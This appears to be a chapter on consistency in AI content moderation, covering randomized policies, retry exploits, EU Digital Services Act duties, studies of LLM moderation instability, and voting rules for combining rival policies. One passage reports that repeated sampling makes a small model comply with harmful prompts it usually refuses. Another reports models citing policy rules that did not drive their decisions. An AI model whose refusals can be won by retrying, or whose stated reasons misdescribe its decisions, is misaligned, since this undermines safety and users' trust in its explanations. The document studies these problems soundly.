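A system that keeps redrawing its preferences can also lose money to someone who trades with it. Suppose an office uses an AI agent to order paper, and 60% of the staff prefer recycled paper while 40% prefer bright white. The agent draws one of these preferences each month and pays the supplier $10 to change the current order if it doesn't match.

After the first month, the current order always matches the previous draw. The agent pays a fee whenever two successive draws differ, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. It pays an average of 0.48 fees a month, or about $58 a year, for as long as the arrangement lasts. An agent committed to either kind of paper pays for one change at most.

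Philosophers and economists call this a *money pump*. The usual example is a person with cyclical preferences, who pays to swap *a* for *b*, *b* for *c* and *c* for *a*, and ends up with what she had at the start, but less money. The office agent can be exploited without a cycle, because its preference between two kinds of paper keeps reversing.

Nobody in the office has changed their mind, even though the agent gets what it prefers each time it pays to switch. Paying for changes might be reasonable for a person whose tastes really changed every month. The staff get recycled paper in about 60% of months, and a single draw at the start would give them the same 60% chance in any month for one fee at most. If both camps should get some of what they want, the office could order recycled paper from January to July and white paper for the rest of the year, which gives nearly the same shares with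 only two changes a year.

An agent that thought ahead would notice that it might soon be paying to reverse today's change. It could refuse to pay, but it would then have to keep the current order regardless of the next draw, which is a form of commitment.

Storing the result of each comparison is only a partial solution. If the agent samples its preferences among three kinds of paper one pair at a time, it may end up with a cycle, as the platform did with its three treatments for jokes. Once the agent has stored the cycle, a supplier can offer the right swap each month and collect a fee every time. The agent has to store a whole ranking to be safe.

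### Storing the draw

The platform can prevent simple retries by drawing once and reusing the result. It doesn't need to keep a list of past draws if it assigns policies by account number. For example, it can convert each account number into a value from 0 to 99 and apply R to accounts with values below 60. If support for R falls to 55%, only accounts with values from 55 to 59 change policy.

Limiting each person to one draw works only if the platform can recognize the same person. If she can open a new account, she can get a new draw. The H-1B lottery uses passports to identify people, but people renew their passports or change their names, and refugees may not have a passport at all. DHS had to allow for all of these cases. Many people would also object to showing a passport before posting.

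Storing one draw for each person can also be exploited. About 40% of accounts then have permanent permission to post demeaning jokes, and their owners can post for others. In a group of five friends, the chance that at least one has such an account is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, the same as the chance that one person succeeds at least once in five tries with a new draw each time.

The platform could instead store the draw for each joke, so that the first decision applies to everyone who posts it. It would then have to decide what counts as the same joke. Storing the draw is useless if changing a comma leads to a new one. Grouping jokes by meaning requires a rule about which differences matter, and the wider the groups, the closer the platform comes to having one policy for all demeaning jokes.

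### Limits on retries and a single draw for everyone

A limit on resubmissions reduces the advantage of persistence but doesn't remove it. With two tries, a user has a 64% chance of getting K, compared with 40% for one try. Allowing only one try leaves no way to correct mistakes. If a moderator misreads a harmless post, its author should be able to appeal. The platform can allow this by letting an appeal check how it applied the policy without drawing a new one.

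Zhang and colleagues studied limits of this kind for conferences, along with a system in which earlier reviews follow a paper when authors resubmit it. The main benefit was less work for reviewers, with quality the same or slightly better. In some cases the benefit was marginal. This part of their analysis covers only their simplest model, and they describe it as preliminary.

Keeping earlier reviews makes sense because each one contains some evidence about the paper's quality, whereas earlier draws between R and K contain none about a joke. If the platform kept the draws anyway and followed whichever policy had come up more often, it would in effect move towards majority rule, as it did with large panels of users.

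A single draw for all users removes the reason to retry, because the same policy applies to every account and every version of a joke. But it has a 40% chance of imposing the smaller camp's policy on everyone, and the losing camp will want another draw. If a large enough protest can trigger one, people can retry by organizing protests instead of reposting jokes. The platform therefore has to decide in advance when it will draw again.

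The operator may also be tempted to retry. A manager who prefers K could run the draw in private until K came up and announce only the last result. She would have a 92% chance of getting K within five attempts. The platform can prevent this by announcing the draw in advance and holding it in front of witnesses.

### When unpredictability helps

A fixed, known rule can also be exploited. Suppose a company requires receipts for expense claims of $50 or more. Employees soon learn that nobody checks a claim for $49, and some start adding $10 to their smaller claims. Any published limit, including a policy of removing only jokes that contain a threat, shows people how far they can go.

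The company could respond by asking for receipts for 10% of the smaller claims, chosen at random. An employee who adds $10 to a claim keeps it 90% of the time, so her expected gain is $9. If the penalty for getting caught is more than $90, her expected loss is larger. Repeated attempts now increase her risk, because a single check is enough to expose her. By the retry formula, an employee who does this 20 times has an 88% chance of getting caught at least once.

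When a company checks expense claims at random, all employees have to follow the same rule, which is to claim only what they spent. The draw determines which claims the company checks, and honest employees lose only the time it takes to find a receipt. But the company must draw again for every claim. If it reused an earlier result, an employee who knew that her claims were exempt could cheat safely. The company also has to wait until she can no longer withdraw a claim before it draws, or she could withdraw it when asked for a receipt.

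Security patrols use the same idea. Suppose an airport has two terminals but only one patrol. For an attacker, success is worth 3 at the main terminal and 1 at the small one, and meeting the patrol costs 3 at either. He can watch the airport for weeks before he chooses:

| Patrol schedule | Attacker's expected result at the main terminal | At the small terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the main terminal | −3 | +1 |
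| Always at the small terminal | +3 | −3 |
| 60% main, 40% small, drawn daily | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Under either fixed schedule, the attacker goes where the patrol isn't. With the daily draw, he expects a loss at both terminals even if he knows the exact probabilities, so he does better to stay away. Any probability between 50% and 75% of patrolling the main terminal has this effect. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport started scheduling its road checkpoints and dog patrols with a program based on this kind of calculation. Its effect on attackers is hard to measure because airport attacks are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence of deterrence.

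Like the audits of removed jokes, the daily draw is randomness within a single policy. Its 60/40 split is based on what an attacker could gain or lose at each terminal, not on disagreement among the officers. The rules for travellers are the same every day, even though a checkpoint may stop one driver and let the next one through.

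## Content moderation: what consistency requires and how far AI systems achieve it

Like a driver at an airport checkpoint, a user whose joke is removed from a platform needs to be able to look up the rule and see that it applies to others too. Even if the platform decided correctly, she also needs to be able to learn why her joke broke the rule and object if a moderator misread it. The European Union made these legal duties in its Digital Services Act (2022), which has applied in full since February 2024.

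### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 14 requires a platform to explain in its terms and conditions, in clear and unambiguous language, what it restricts and how it moderates, including any use of algorithms. The platform must also enforce its restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner".

Suppose the platform draws between R (remove demeaning jokes) and K (keep them unless they threaten someone), with a 60% chance of R for each post. It could state this clearly as "We remove demeaning jokes with a probability of 60%," but a user still couldn't tell whether she may post her joke. Proportionality is a bigger problem. If the platform has to remove these jokes to protect the people they demean, it fails to protect them 40 times out of 100, and if it doesn't have to, it silences 60 users out of 100 without a good enough reason. Each user gets either a ban or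 full permission, so sampling isn't the moderate restriction that a defender might call it. The platform could restrict the jokes moderately by applying a milder measure, such as a warning, to all of them.

Article 17 requires a platform to give a statement of reasons whenever it removes a post or makes it less visible. If the platform relies on its own rules, it has to name the rule and explain why the post breaks it. It also has to give the facts it relied on, mention any automated tools it used, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. In the earlier example of two identical jokes, a platform that samples can truthfully write that the removed joke broke R, but that doesn't explain why the other user's copy is still up.

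Article 20 requires all but the smallest online platforms to accept complaints, free of charge, for at least six months after a decision. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform has to handle complaints without discriminating or acting arbitrarily, and can't leave them entirely to automated systems.

A platform that samples must therefore decide whether an appeal includes a new draw. Suppose it does, and everyone who dislikes a decision appeals once. Then 24 of the 60 removed jokes (40%) go back up, and 24 of the 40 that stayed up (60%) come down. The platform has reversed 48 of its 100 decisions without finding a mistake, and the number of removals is still 60. People who keep appealing gain a further advantage from the extra draws. If the platform keeps the original draw, a reviewer can still correct a misreading, such as a joke wrongly judged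 demeaning. But the reviewer has to disregard the identical joke that stayed up, although it's the user's best evidence.

The Act doesn't mention random policies, so this is an argument about its requirements, not a settled interpretation. The argument also depends on how often the platform draws a policy. If it draws once for the whole system and gets R, it can publish R, cite it in every statement of reasons and apply it in every appeal. If it draws once per person, it can tell each user which policy applies to her, but she can still complain that her neighbour's is more lenient.

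### Three causes of inconsistency

A platform can publish R, promise to apply it to everyone, and still treat identical jokes differently because its software is unreliable. Researchers have measured a good deal of inconsistency in AI moderation, but their figures combine problems that need different remedies:

| Cause | How to detect it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Random output | Submit the same post with the same instructions several times | Reduce the randomness or store the first decision |
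| Sensitivity to wording | Rephrase the instructions without changing their meaning | Test the wording, then keep it fixed |
| Different policies | Look for posts on which each system is stable but the systems disagree | Choose one of the policies |

Researchers have to run each system more than once to tell these causes apart. If two systems follow the same policy but each changes its answer between runs on 10% of posts, they will disagree with each other on about 10%. Only disagreement beyond that level suggests a difference in policy.

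### Equally accurate models that disagree

Chance during training can also affect a system's later decisions. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained the same language model 40 times to recognise toxic text, changing only the random seed, a number that determines details such as the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a public model of the same type. For 34% of the test sentences, at least two of these versions gave different classifications.

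Gomez and colleagues overstate the problem by comparing it to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. A sentence counts as disputed even if 34 versions agree and one doesn't, so adding versions can raise the share of disputed sentences but never lower it. Two versions picked at random disagreed on only 8.3% of sentences, and disputed sentences split about 86 to 14 on average. By comparison, two draws from the 60/40 lottery disagree on 48% of demeaning jokes.

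This kind of chance enters once for the whole system, when a platform picks a version. That version can then give identical posts the same label every time. But nobody chose the rule that separates the disputed posts, and a user can't tell from her own case that a version trained with another seed would not have flagged her post. Gomez and colleagues argue that people are entitled to decisions based on rules they can understand and challenge. They also found that versions disagreed on sentences that human labellers had judged unanimously, and that disagreement was more common on anti-LGBTQ text (35% of sentences) than on text attacking women or men (about 30%).

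These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models were small and not very accurate. The public model was right on only 58% of one difficult dataset. Platforms increasingly use large language models, which can add new randomness to every decision.

### The same input more than once

A language model's *temperature* controls how randomly it chooses words. At temperature 0, the model is supposed to pick the most likely word every time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested the effect of temperature on models that grade other models' answers. Over repeated trials, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell from 13.3% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at temperature 0. GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and one of the 29 questions still had a flip rate of 50%. The likely reasons are small differences in how the provider's computers round numbers and group requests. So a platform can't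 assume that temperature 0 makes its decisions repeatable.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a similar test of refusals. The researchers sent 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, under 20 combinations of seed and temperature. On 32% of the prompts, the model switched at least once between refusing, partly complying and complying. This figure, too, counts a prompt even if only one of its 20 answers differed, so a model that departed from its usual answer just 2% of the time would score about 33%. But the instability was concentrated in certain prompts. About 14% showed substantial instability, while most of the others gave the same result every time.

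Neither experiment tested the moderation of users' posts. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) repeated a moderation test five times in *BELLS-O*, but they report overall rates for each system, such as the share of harmful items it caught. A steady rate wouldn't show that each item got the same decision every time. If a system removed each of 1,400 jokes with a probability of 60%, its removal rate would vary by only about 1.3 percentage points from run to run, but nearly half of its individual decisions would change. The test also left out borderline items, where most changes in decisions would probably occur.

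### The same policy in other words

A small change to a prompt can affect a model's decisions more than running the same prompt again. *Safety-Flag* (2026) asked models to answer with one letter for "flag" and another for "do not flag". With the original prompt, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless items in one test. The rate fell to 33% when the two letters were swapped, and to 49% when the policy was paraphrased instead. On another test, the swap moved Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, from over-flagging to under-flagging. It wrongly flagged 26% of harmless items and missed 6% of harmful ones with the original prompt. After the swap, it wrongly flagged 4% and missed 46%.

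No community wanted a stricter rule under one lettering than under the other, so these shifts don't reflect disagreement between people. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) also found that the structure of a policy prompt changed which posts a model flagged. Performance stayed fairly steady for posts about self-harm but varied much more for illegal goods and general harm. An average score could hide these changes, because two versions of a prompt can be about equally accurate and still make different mistakes.

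Larger and newer models seem more consistent. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models several versions of the social network Bluesky's policy. The shortest described only the labels moderators can apply, and the longest added detailed rules and the reasons for the policy. About 95% to 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same across these versions.

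This is a good result, but most posts on a social network are harmless under any version of the rules. If a model reduced its flags from 8% of posts to 4%, it could leave 96% of its decisions unchanged while sparing half of the users it would have flagged. Detailed rules did roughly halve how often the models flagged posts, and brought the models closer to human reviewers. A platform would learn more from the share of decisions that change among borderline posts.

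### Systems that follow different policies

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. They combined 125 groups with standard hateful, neutral and positive phrases, so that only the target changed between sentences. They deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech and set the temperature to 0 where they could.

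On the hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service, on a scale from 0 to 1. For sentences about "woke people", the scores ranged from 0.417 to 0.943. These gaps don't translate directly into different removal rates, because some scores measure a system's confidence, others rate the content, and a platform can choose its own cut-off. But they show that a platform may be buying much of its actual policy from a supplier without having read it.

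Some of the differences between systems are easy to state as rival rules. The Annenberg School for Communication gives the example of a sentence that calls all members of a group great people but refers to them by a slur. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated slurs as harmful even in positive sentences, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. People also disagree about which should count more. Making either kind of system less random wouldn't settle which rule a platform should follow, and switching between systems at random would apply both rules to users.

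### Classifiers that read the policy

An operator can commit to one policy by writing it down and giving it to a model along with each post. The operator can then change the rule by editing the text, without training a new model, and can publish the same text for users. Older classifiers learned their rule from labelled examples, so nobody could read it directly.

To test this, Majumdar and colleagues collected 4,000 Bluesky posts in four groups and labelled them by hand. They gave the models Bluesky's label descriptions and guidelines, plus detailed rules from a supplier of its automated labels. These came to about 3,000 words, compared with more than 26,000 in Meta's policy. In the group of 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the posts the reviewers judged to be violations, and 55% of the posts it flagged were violations. Bluesky's own system found only 12% of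 the violations but flagged no posts wrongly. These percentages are rough because only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were violations.

Another of their groups of posts is more relevant to equal treatment. The researchers took 1,000 posts that Bluesky's system had labelled and found the 1,000 most similar unlabelled posts. The reviewers judged 35% of the unlabelled posts to be violations as well, and about 16% of the labelled posts to be acceptable. Bluesky isn't known to sample between policies, but the affected users may see much the same results as if it did.

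Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually made the same decision after reading the same text, but when they disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. One might cite the definition of rude content while the other cited an exception to it. Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and often disagreed themselves. When one model called a post rude and the other called it acceptable, the researchers agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time. These disagreements come from a gap in the policy, not from randomness in the models, and the operator can close the gap by adding a rule or an example that applies to everyone.

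Operators can also give a model past decisions instead of written rules, much as some courts rely on precedent. With well-chosen examples, the best models did about as well as with the full policy, but Gemma 4 took more than six times as long per post. Choosing the past cases most similar to each new post made the models flag too many posts. Examples are harder for users to follow than a rule, because users have to work out what the cases have in common.

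A specialised safety model isn't necessarily better at following a platform's policy. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, did worse on the Bluesky posts than the general model it came from, even with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. Shieldstral, a model designed to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts, while the human reviewers flagged 2.7%.

Even a model given the policy may not apply it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed. At least five people from the targeted community had judged each post. No system reliably matched their judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The researchers could steer only systems that had the policy in the prompt, and adding definitions changed the models' explanations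 more than their decisions.

That finding is a warning for anyone who wants a model to write the statements of reasons that Article 17 requires, because a model can fluently cite the right rule even when that rule had little to do with its decision. Other systems, such as WildGuard, report whether a message is harmful but not which kind of harm they found, so a platform can't tell from the output which rule to cite. A platform can test for both problems by changing the part of the policy that a model cites and checking whether the decision changes too.

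### Juries of modelled people

A written policy leaves some judgments open, such as whether a joke is demeaning, so someone has to decide whose judgment counts. The jury that Sorensen and colleagues suggest for moderation makes this choice explicit. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) developed the method in *Jury Learning*. They train a model to predict how each labeller would rate a post. The platform then decides who sits on the jury, for example by reserving half the seats for members of the group that a joke targets. The system fills the seats with modelled labellers, repeats this with many juries and reports the median jury's verdict. When practitioners composed their own juries, 14% of decisions changed.

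Taking the median over many juries matters because drawing a single jury at random for each joke would again leave the decision to chance. With 12 jurors and 60% of users in favour of removal, about two thirds of juries would vote to remove the joke, about a sixth would vote to keep it, and the rest would tie. The median over many juries, like the majority of a very large panel, is nearly always removal.

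If the jury mirrors the population, taking the median doesn't protect a minority. But a jury does make it clear whose views the platform chose to count, and the platform can publish and defend that choice. For instance, the targets of a joke may know better than other users whether it demeans them, which is a reason to give them more seats. The jurors' answers are predictions of what people would say, so the platform also has to check them against real people's answers.

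### Keeping disagreement in the training data

Disagreement among labellers can be useful without entering the final decision. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, collected ratings of chatbot replies from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They trained seven models to avoid toxic replies and varied how they combined the ratings:

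| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings kept separately | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings during training reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's. This is not evidence for proportional sampling, though both methods take minority views into account. The ratings influenced the models during training, and the researchers then tested the trained models at temperature 0, which minimizes randomness in the replies.

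The other results in the table support the same conclusion. Averaging replaces the disagreement with a single number, and it did about as well as keeping every rating. Using one person's rating, the closest of these methods to drawing a person at random, did slightly worse than using the majority rating. An average keeps information about how strongly people object that a majority label discards. If two people rate a reply 3 out of 5 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 3 and the average is 3.7, which rounds to 4.

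Keeping all the ratings may have helped partly because it provided more data, about three ratings per reply instead of one. The unanimous set was also small, because raters disagreed on 85% of the replies. Ali and colleagues measured toxicity with another language model, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Their results are a good reason to collect dissenting ratings and use them to build a policy, but they did not test whether two users who post the same thing should get different decisions.

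### Treating a reply as a policy

Chatbot developers have a related problem, because very different people send a model the same message. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, suggests that since Claude usually can't verify who is asking, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message in a given context and ask which way of responding would be best overall. The constitution says Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to do serious harm. Claude can grant others even if most senders have bad intentions, because little harm could result or the benefits are large.

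This exercise deals with uncertainty about who is asking rather than disagreement about rules, but it shows why a reply has effects beyond one conversation. If refusing is the best response to a dangerous request, a model that grants it 40% of the time gives the one dangerous sender a good chance of getting help on the first attempt. Anthropic points out that copies of a model share weights, so their choices are strongly correlated and a consistent mistake can add up. Random replies would make the copies less alike, but they wouldn't help Anthropic identify which replies were mistakes.

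OpenAI addresses consistency more directly in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Under the fairness section of the 2025 versions, the assistant should apply the same reasoning and standards in similar situations. When a question compares people or groups, the answer should vary only for relevant legal, moral or contextual reasons. A random number seems unlikely to be such a reason, though a user's age or a hospital's instructions could be.

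Both companies' approaches allow a chatbot to explain a refusal differently to different people, as long as the decision is the same for all of them. These documents describe what the companies intend, but the experiments on repeated runs show that a model's behaviour can fall short of those intentions.

### Changing the rule

A committed policy will sometimes turn out to be wrong, so consistency can't require keeping it forever. Suppose the platform has followed R for a year and decides to replace it with C, which keeps demeaning jokes behind a warning. It announces and explains the change on 1 June and applies C to everyone from 1 July. A joke from June may then get a different decision from an identical joke in July. Unlike a user who loses a random draw between policies, the user who posted in June can learn what changed and why, and the change took effect on the same date for all users.

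Article 14 requires platforms to inform users of significant changes to their terms. Advance notice matters most when a rule becomes stricter, because users may need time to change what they post or save what they have written. If a new kind of abuse spreads quickly, the platform may have to act at once, but it can still publish the new rule with its date and reasons.

Posts removed before the policy change need their own rules. Someone whose joke came down on 20 June might appeal on 5 July, since the complaint period lasts at least six months. The platform should decide separately whether the removal was correct under R and whether the joke may go back up under C. Even if the removal was correct, the platform no longer has a reason to keep the joke down. It could restore all such jokes with a warning, or at least those of users who ask. Restoring only the jokes of users who complain loudest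 would bring back the unequal treatment that the policy change was meant to avoid.

When a rule becomes stricter, the platform can take down older posts, but it shouldn't suspend people for posting what it allowed at the time. It may have good reasons to leave older posts up, for example if removing old jokes would make thousands of later conversations unintelligible. It should then include that exception in its published policy and apply it to every post made before the rule changed.

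A policy can also change without anyone editing its text, when the platform or its supplier replaces the model that applies it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that moderation by language models changed over time in ways the companies hadn't documented, and that it differed between products from the same company. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the test requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The lower rate may well be an improvement, since the researchers had chosen content that needed little or no moderation, but users had no announcement telling them what to expect.

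OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec and a record of changes, so outsiders can see when the stated rules changed. A platform can check whether its decisions would change too by running the old and new models several times on a fixed set of difficult posts before switching. If 4% of decisions would change on a platform that makes a million a day, the switch would affect 40,000 a day. The platform should review a sample of these to see whether the new model is correcting mistakes or following a different rule. If it's following a different rule, the platform should either fix the model or announce the rule with a date.

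## Building one policy out of rival ones

The main objection to a committed policy is that the same users may lose every time, even if the platform publishes its rule, applies it to everyone and announces every change with a date. If 60% of users back R (remove demeaning jokes) and 40% back K (keep them unless they threaten someone), commitment seems to leave the 40% with nothing.

### The minority that always loses

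Losing a vote isn't unfair in itself. Suppose the platform settles ten questions by majority vote, and each one splits users 60 to 40. If people's opinions on one question are unrelated to their opinions on the others, each user can expect to win about six votes and has about a one in 10,000 chance (0.4¹⁰) of losing all ten. But if the same 40% take the losing side each time, they lose all ten, even though the average user still wins six.

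A group that loses every time is a *permanent minority*. Its members dislike the decisions, and they also object that the majority has no reason to listen to them. Where majorities change, today's winners do have a reason, because they may need other people's votes tomorrow. Maximal lotteries don't help a permanent minority, because they follow the majority whenever one option beats all the others.

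Proportional sampling gives the minority 40% of the decisions but treats identical cases differently. The minority can instead influence the content of a single policy. Policy C, which keeps demeaning jokes behind a warning, is one such compromise. It depended on someone thinking of it, but there are more systematic ways to look for similar policies.

### Welfare floors

Suppose the platform also has to decide about swearing, which R's supporters want removed and K's supporters want kept. For each R supporter, removing a joke instead of keeping it is worth 3, and removing a post with swearing is worth 1. For each K supporter, either removal is worth −1. As in the earlier impact calculations, zero is what people get if a coin decides, so always removing jokes gives an R supporter half of 3, or 1.5, per joke. The table shows welfare for one joke and one post with swearing:

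| What the platform does | R's supporters | K's supporters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes both | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.80 |
| Removes jokes, keeps swearing | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
| Keeps both | −2.0 | 1.0 | −0.80 |
| Samples 60/40 on each post | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.16 |

A platform that maximizes average welfare removes both jokes and swearing, which leaves K's supporters worse off than a coin flip would. Wojtowicz and colleagues let the designer add a *welfare floor*, a level below which nobody's welfare may fall. The system then picks the behaviour with the highest weighted sum of everyone's welfare among those that meet every floor. With a floor of zero, the platform removes jokes and keeps swearing. Both camps do better than under sampling, and two identical posts always get the same decision.

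Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor works by changing people's weights. If person *n* starts with weight *w*ₙ, the solution also maximizes a sum in which her weight is *w*ₙ + *η*ₙ. The extra weight *η*ₙ is never negative and can be positive only if her welfare ends up exactly at her floor. In the example, K's supporters start with a total weight of 0.4. Keeping swearing is best once their weight reaches 0.6, because it then balances the weight of R's supporters. Removing jokes remains best until the weight of K's supporters reaches 1.8.

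Setting the floor at zero lowers average welfare from 0.8 to 0.6 units. K's supporters gain because the platform keeps swearing, which R's supporters don't mind much, so each unit K's supporters gain lowers the average by only 0.2. To raise the floor above zero, the platform would have to start keeping jokes, and each further unit would lower the average by 1.4. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in general, each increase in a floor lowers the average by at least as much as an equal increase before it.

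They tested floors on their data about language model responses. Without floors, some people ended up worse off than they would under a coin flip, whether the method was maximizing total welfare, RLHF or random dictatorship. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare dropped more as the floors rose. Most of this loss came from a small number of people whose floors affected the solution. Removing one of them from the data made everyone else better off, so a floor can give a few people with unusual preferences a lot of influence.

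One floor relevant to proportional sampling is the welfare each person would get from random dictatorship. A solution always exists, because the lottery itself meets these floors, and no other option that meets them has a higher average welfare than the solution. In the example, the platform would remove all jokes and 20% of the swearing. K's supporters would get −0.2, as under the lottery, but R's supporters would get 1.2 instead of 0.4.

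That solution still removes a random 20% of the swearing. When only one floor is in effect, the platform never has to randomize on more than one kind of post, and it can often use a sensible distinction instead of chance. For example, if about a fifth of the swearing appears under children's videos, the platform could remove it there and keep it elsewhere.

Floors don't help when the two sides have nothing to trade. If jokes were the only issue, every gain for R's supporters would be a loss for K's, and a floor of zero would force the platform to flip a coin for each joke.

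Floors also reward exaggeration, because they depend on how strongly people say they feel. If K's supporters claimed that losing a joke was worth −2 to them, the platform would remove only 75% of jokes to keep their reported welfare at zero. Their true welfare would rise to 0.25.

Someone also has to choose the weights and floors. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that this concentrates power in whoever chooses them, but that RLHF already sets weights implicitly through the choice of labellers. They also describe a "public spirit" rule, under which people accept a loss if society gains enough, but the mathematics doesn't determine how much is enough. If the rule weights the public gain by γ and the personal loss by 1 − γ, K's supporters should accept the removal of both kinds of post only if 0.8γ is at least 1 − γ, which means γ must be at least about 0.56.

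Which policy is best also depends on the measure being maximized. Suppose policy D is worth 0.9 to 60% of people and 0.4 to the rest, while policy E is worth 0.66 to everyone. D has the higher average (0.70), but E has the higher geometric mean (0.66 against 0.65) and is better for the worst-off. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) propose giving decision-makers a small portfolio of policies that covers the range of such measures, from the average to the welfare of the worst-off person. For a health programme that could contact only some of its beneficiaries, three policies were enough. Whichever measure the staff preferred, one of the three was supposed to achieve at least 60% of the best possible score on that measure. The staff could then compare how each policy affected different age and education groups before committing to one.

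### Voting over whole policies

Adding up people's welfare requires a common scale. Doubling all of one person's welfare numbers may change which policy has the highest total, even though her own ranking of policies stays the same. Alamdari and colleagues avoid this problem by using only each person's ranking.

Ranking policies one by one is difficult because there are so many. A platform that can keep or remove each of 100 kinds of posts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies, even without randomness. Alamdari and colleagues therefore measure volume instead of counting places. The state-action occupancies (how often a policy leads to each situation and action) of all possible policies, including random ones, form a solid shape. A policy's rank for a person is the share of the shape's volume that she likes no better than that policy. This equals the chance that she would like the policy at least as much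 as one picked at random from the shape.

In the example with jokes and swearing, the shape is a square. One side is the probability of removing jokes, and the other is the probability of removing swearing. R's supporters rank "remove jokes, keep swearing" above 83% of the square, and K's supporters rank it above 50%. Different voting rules use these ranks in different ways:

| Rule | What it selects | Rank for R's supporters | Rank for K's supporters |
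|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The favourite of the most people (remove both) | 100% | 0% |
| 90% approval | A policy that the most people rank at 90% or above | 90% to 100% | 0% to 30% |
| Borda | The highest average rank (remove jokes, keep swearing) | 83% | 50% |
| Maximum quantile | The highest rank for the least satisfied person (remove 83% of jokes, keep swearing) | 66% | 66% |
| Proportional veto core | Any policy that no group can block | At least 60% | At least 40% |

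The *proportional veto core* responds most directly to the complaint that majority rule gives a minority of 40% as little as a minority of 4%. K's supporters, with 40% of the people, can block any policy in their bottom 40%, while a group with 4% can block only its bottom 4%. To find a policy that nobody can block, the algorithm takes each person in turn and cuts off the part of the remaining shape they like least, about 1/*n* of the original volume for *n* people. It then picks the policy with the highest total welfare from what is left.

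Alamdari and colleagues also prove that there is always a policy that everyone likes at least as much as 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the others. One such policy is at the shape's centre of mass. By a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, any flat cut through the centre of mass of such a shape leaves at least 1/*e* of the volume on each side. Each person's preferences define one such cut, and she likes the policies on one side of it no more than the policy at the centre.

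The policy at the centre is chosen without regard to what people want, so the maximum quantile rule searches for a better one. But the guarantee depends on randomness. If the platform makes only one yes-or-no decision, the centre is a fair coin flip, which everyone ranks at 50%, while either fixed answer is ranked at 0% by one camp. In the example, the maximum quantile rule also has the platform roll a die to decide which jokes to keep. A platform that wants to commit to a rule could instead keep the mildest sixth of the jokes, or accept the Borda result, which involves no randomness.

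Some of these rules are hard to compute. Under plurality, two people can both have their favourite policy only if those policies don't conflict in any situation. Finding the largest group without such a conflict is a classic problem with no known fast general method, and Alamdari and colleagues prove that even a good approximation is hard to find. Approval voting is hard to compute for thresholds above 7/8 but easy below 1/*e*, where some policy satisfies everyone. The difficulty of Borda is an open question. All the rules ran in under ten minutes on a test problem with 243 situations, six actions and ten people, though preparing the data took up to two hours. Systems with many thousands of people or situations would need better algorithms.

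In the test problem, an inspector could visit at most one of five warehouses at a time, and people cared about different warehouses. Alamdari and colleagues scored each person's welfare from 0 to 1 and reported the Gini index and Nash welfare. The Gini index is 0 if everyone has the same score, and Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the scores, is close to 0 if anyone gets almost nothing.

| Rule | Gini index, five people | Nash welfare, five people | Gini index, ten people | Nash welfare, ten people |
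|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Worst-off person first | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Maximum quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Maximizing total welfare almost ignored one person. But the researchers had given people's penalties different scales at random, which distorts a sum of welfare. If a larger scale had meant that someone had more at stake, it would have been right to give that person more weight. A moderation rule is also often harder to share than an inspector's time.

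Volume can be a misleading measure when there are many kinds of cases. Suppose two camps disagree about 100 kinds of posts that all matter equally. A camp that gets its way on 55 of them ranks the policy above about 96% of all possible policies, because a policy picked at random almost always gives each camp close to 50. For the same reason, a minority of 4% could veto any policy that gave it less than about 45, and a minority of 40% would be guaranteed only about 49. So letting each group veto a share of the volume proportional to its size can lead to outcomes that are far from proportional. Whoever divides posts into kinds also influences the result, even though everybody has an equal vote.

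### A fair share of the issues

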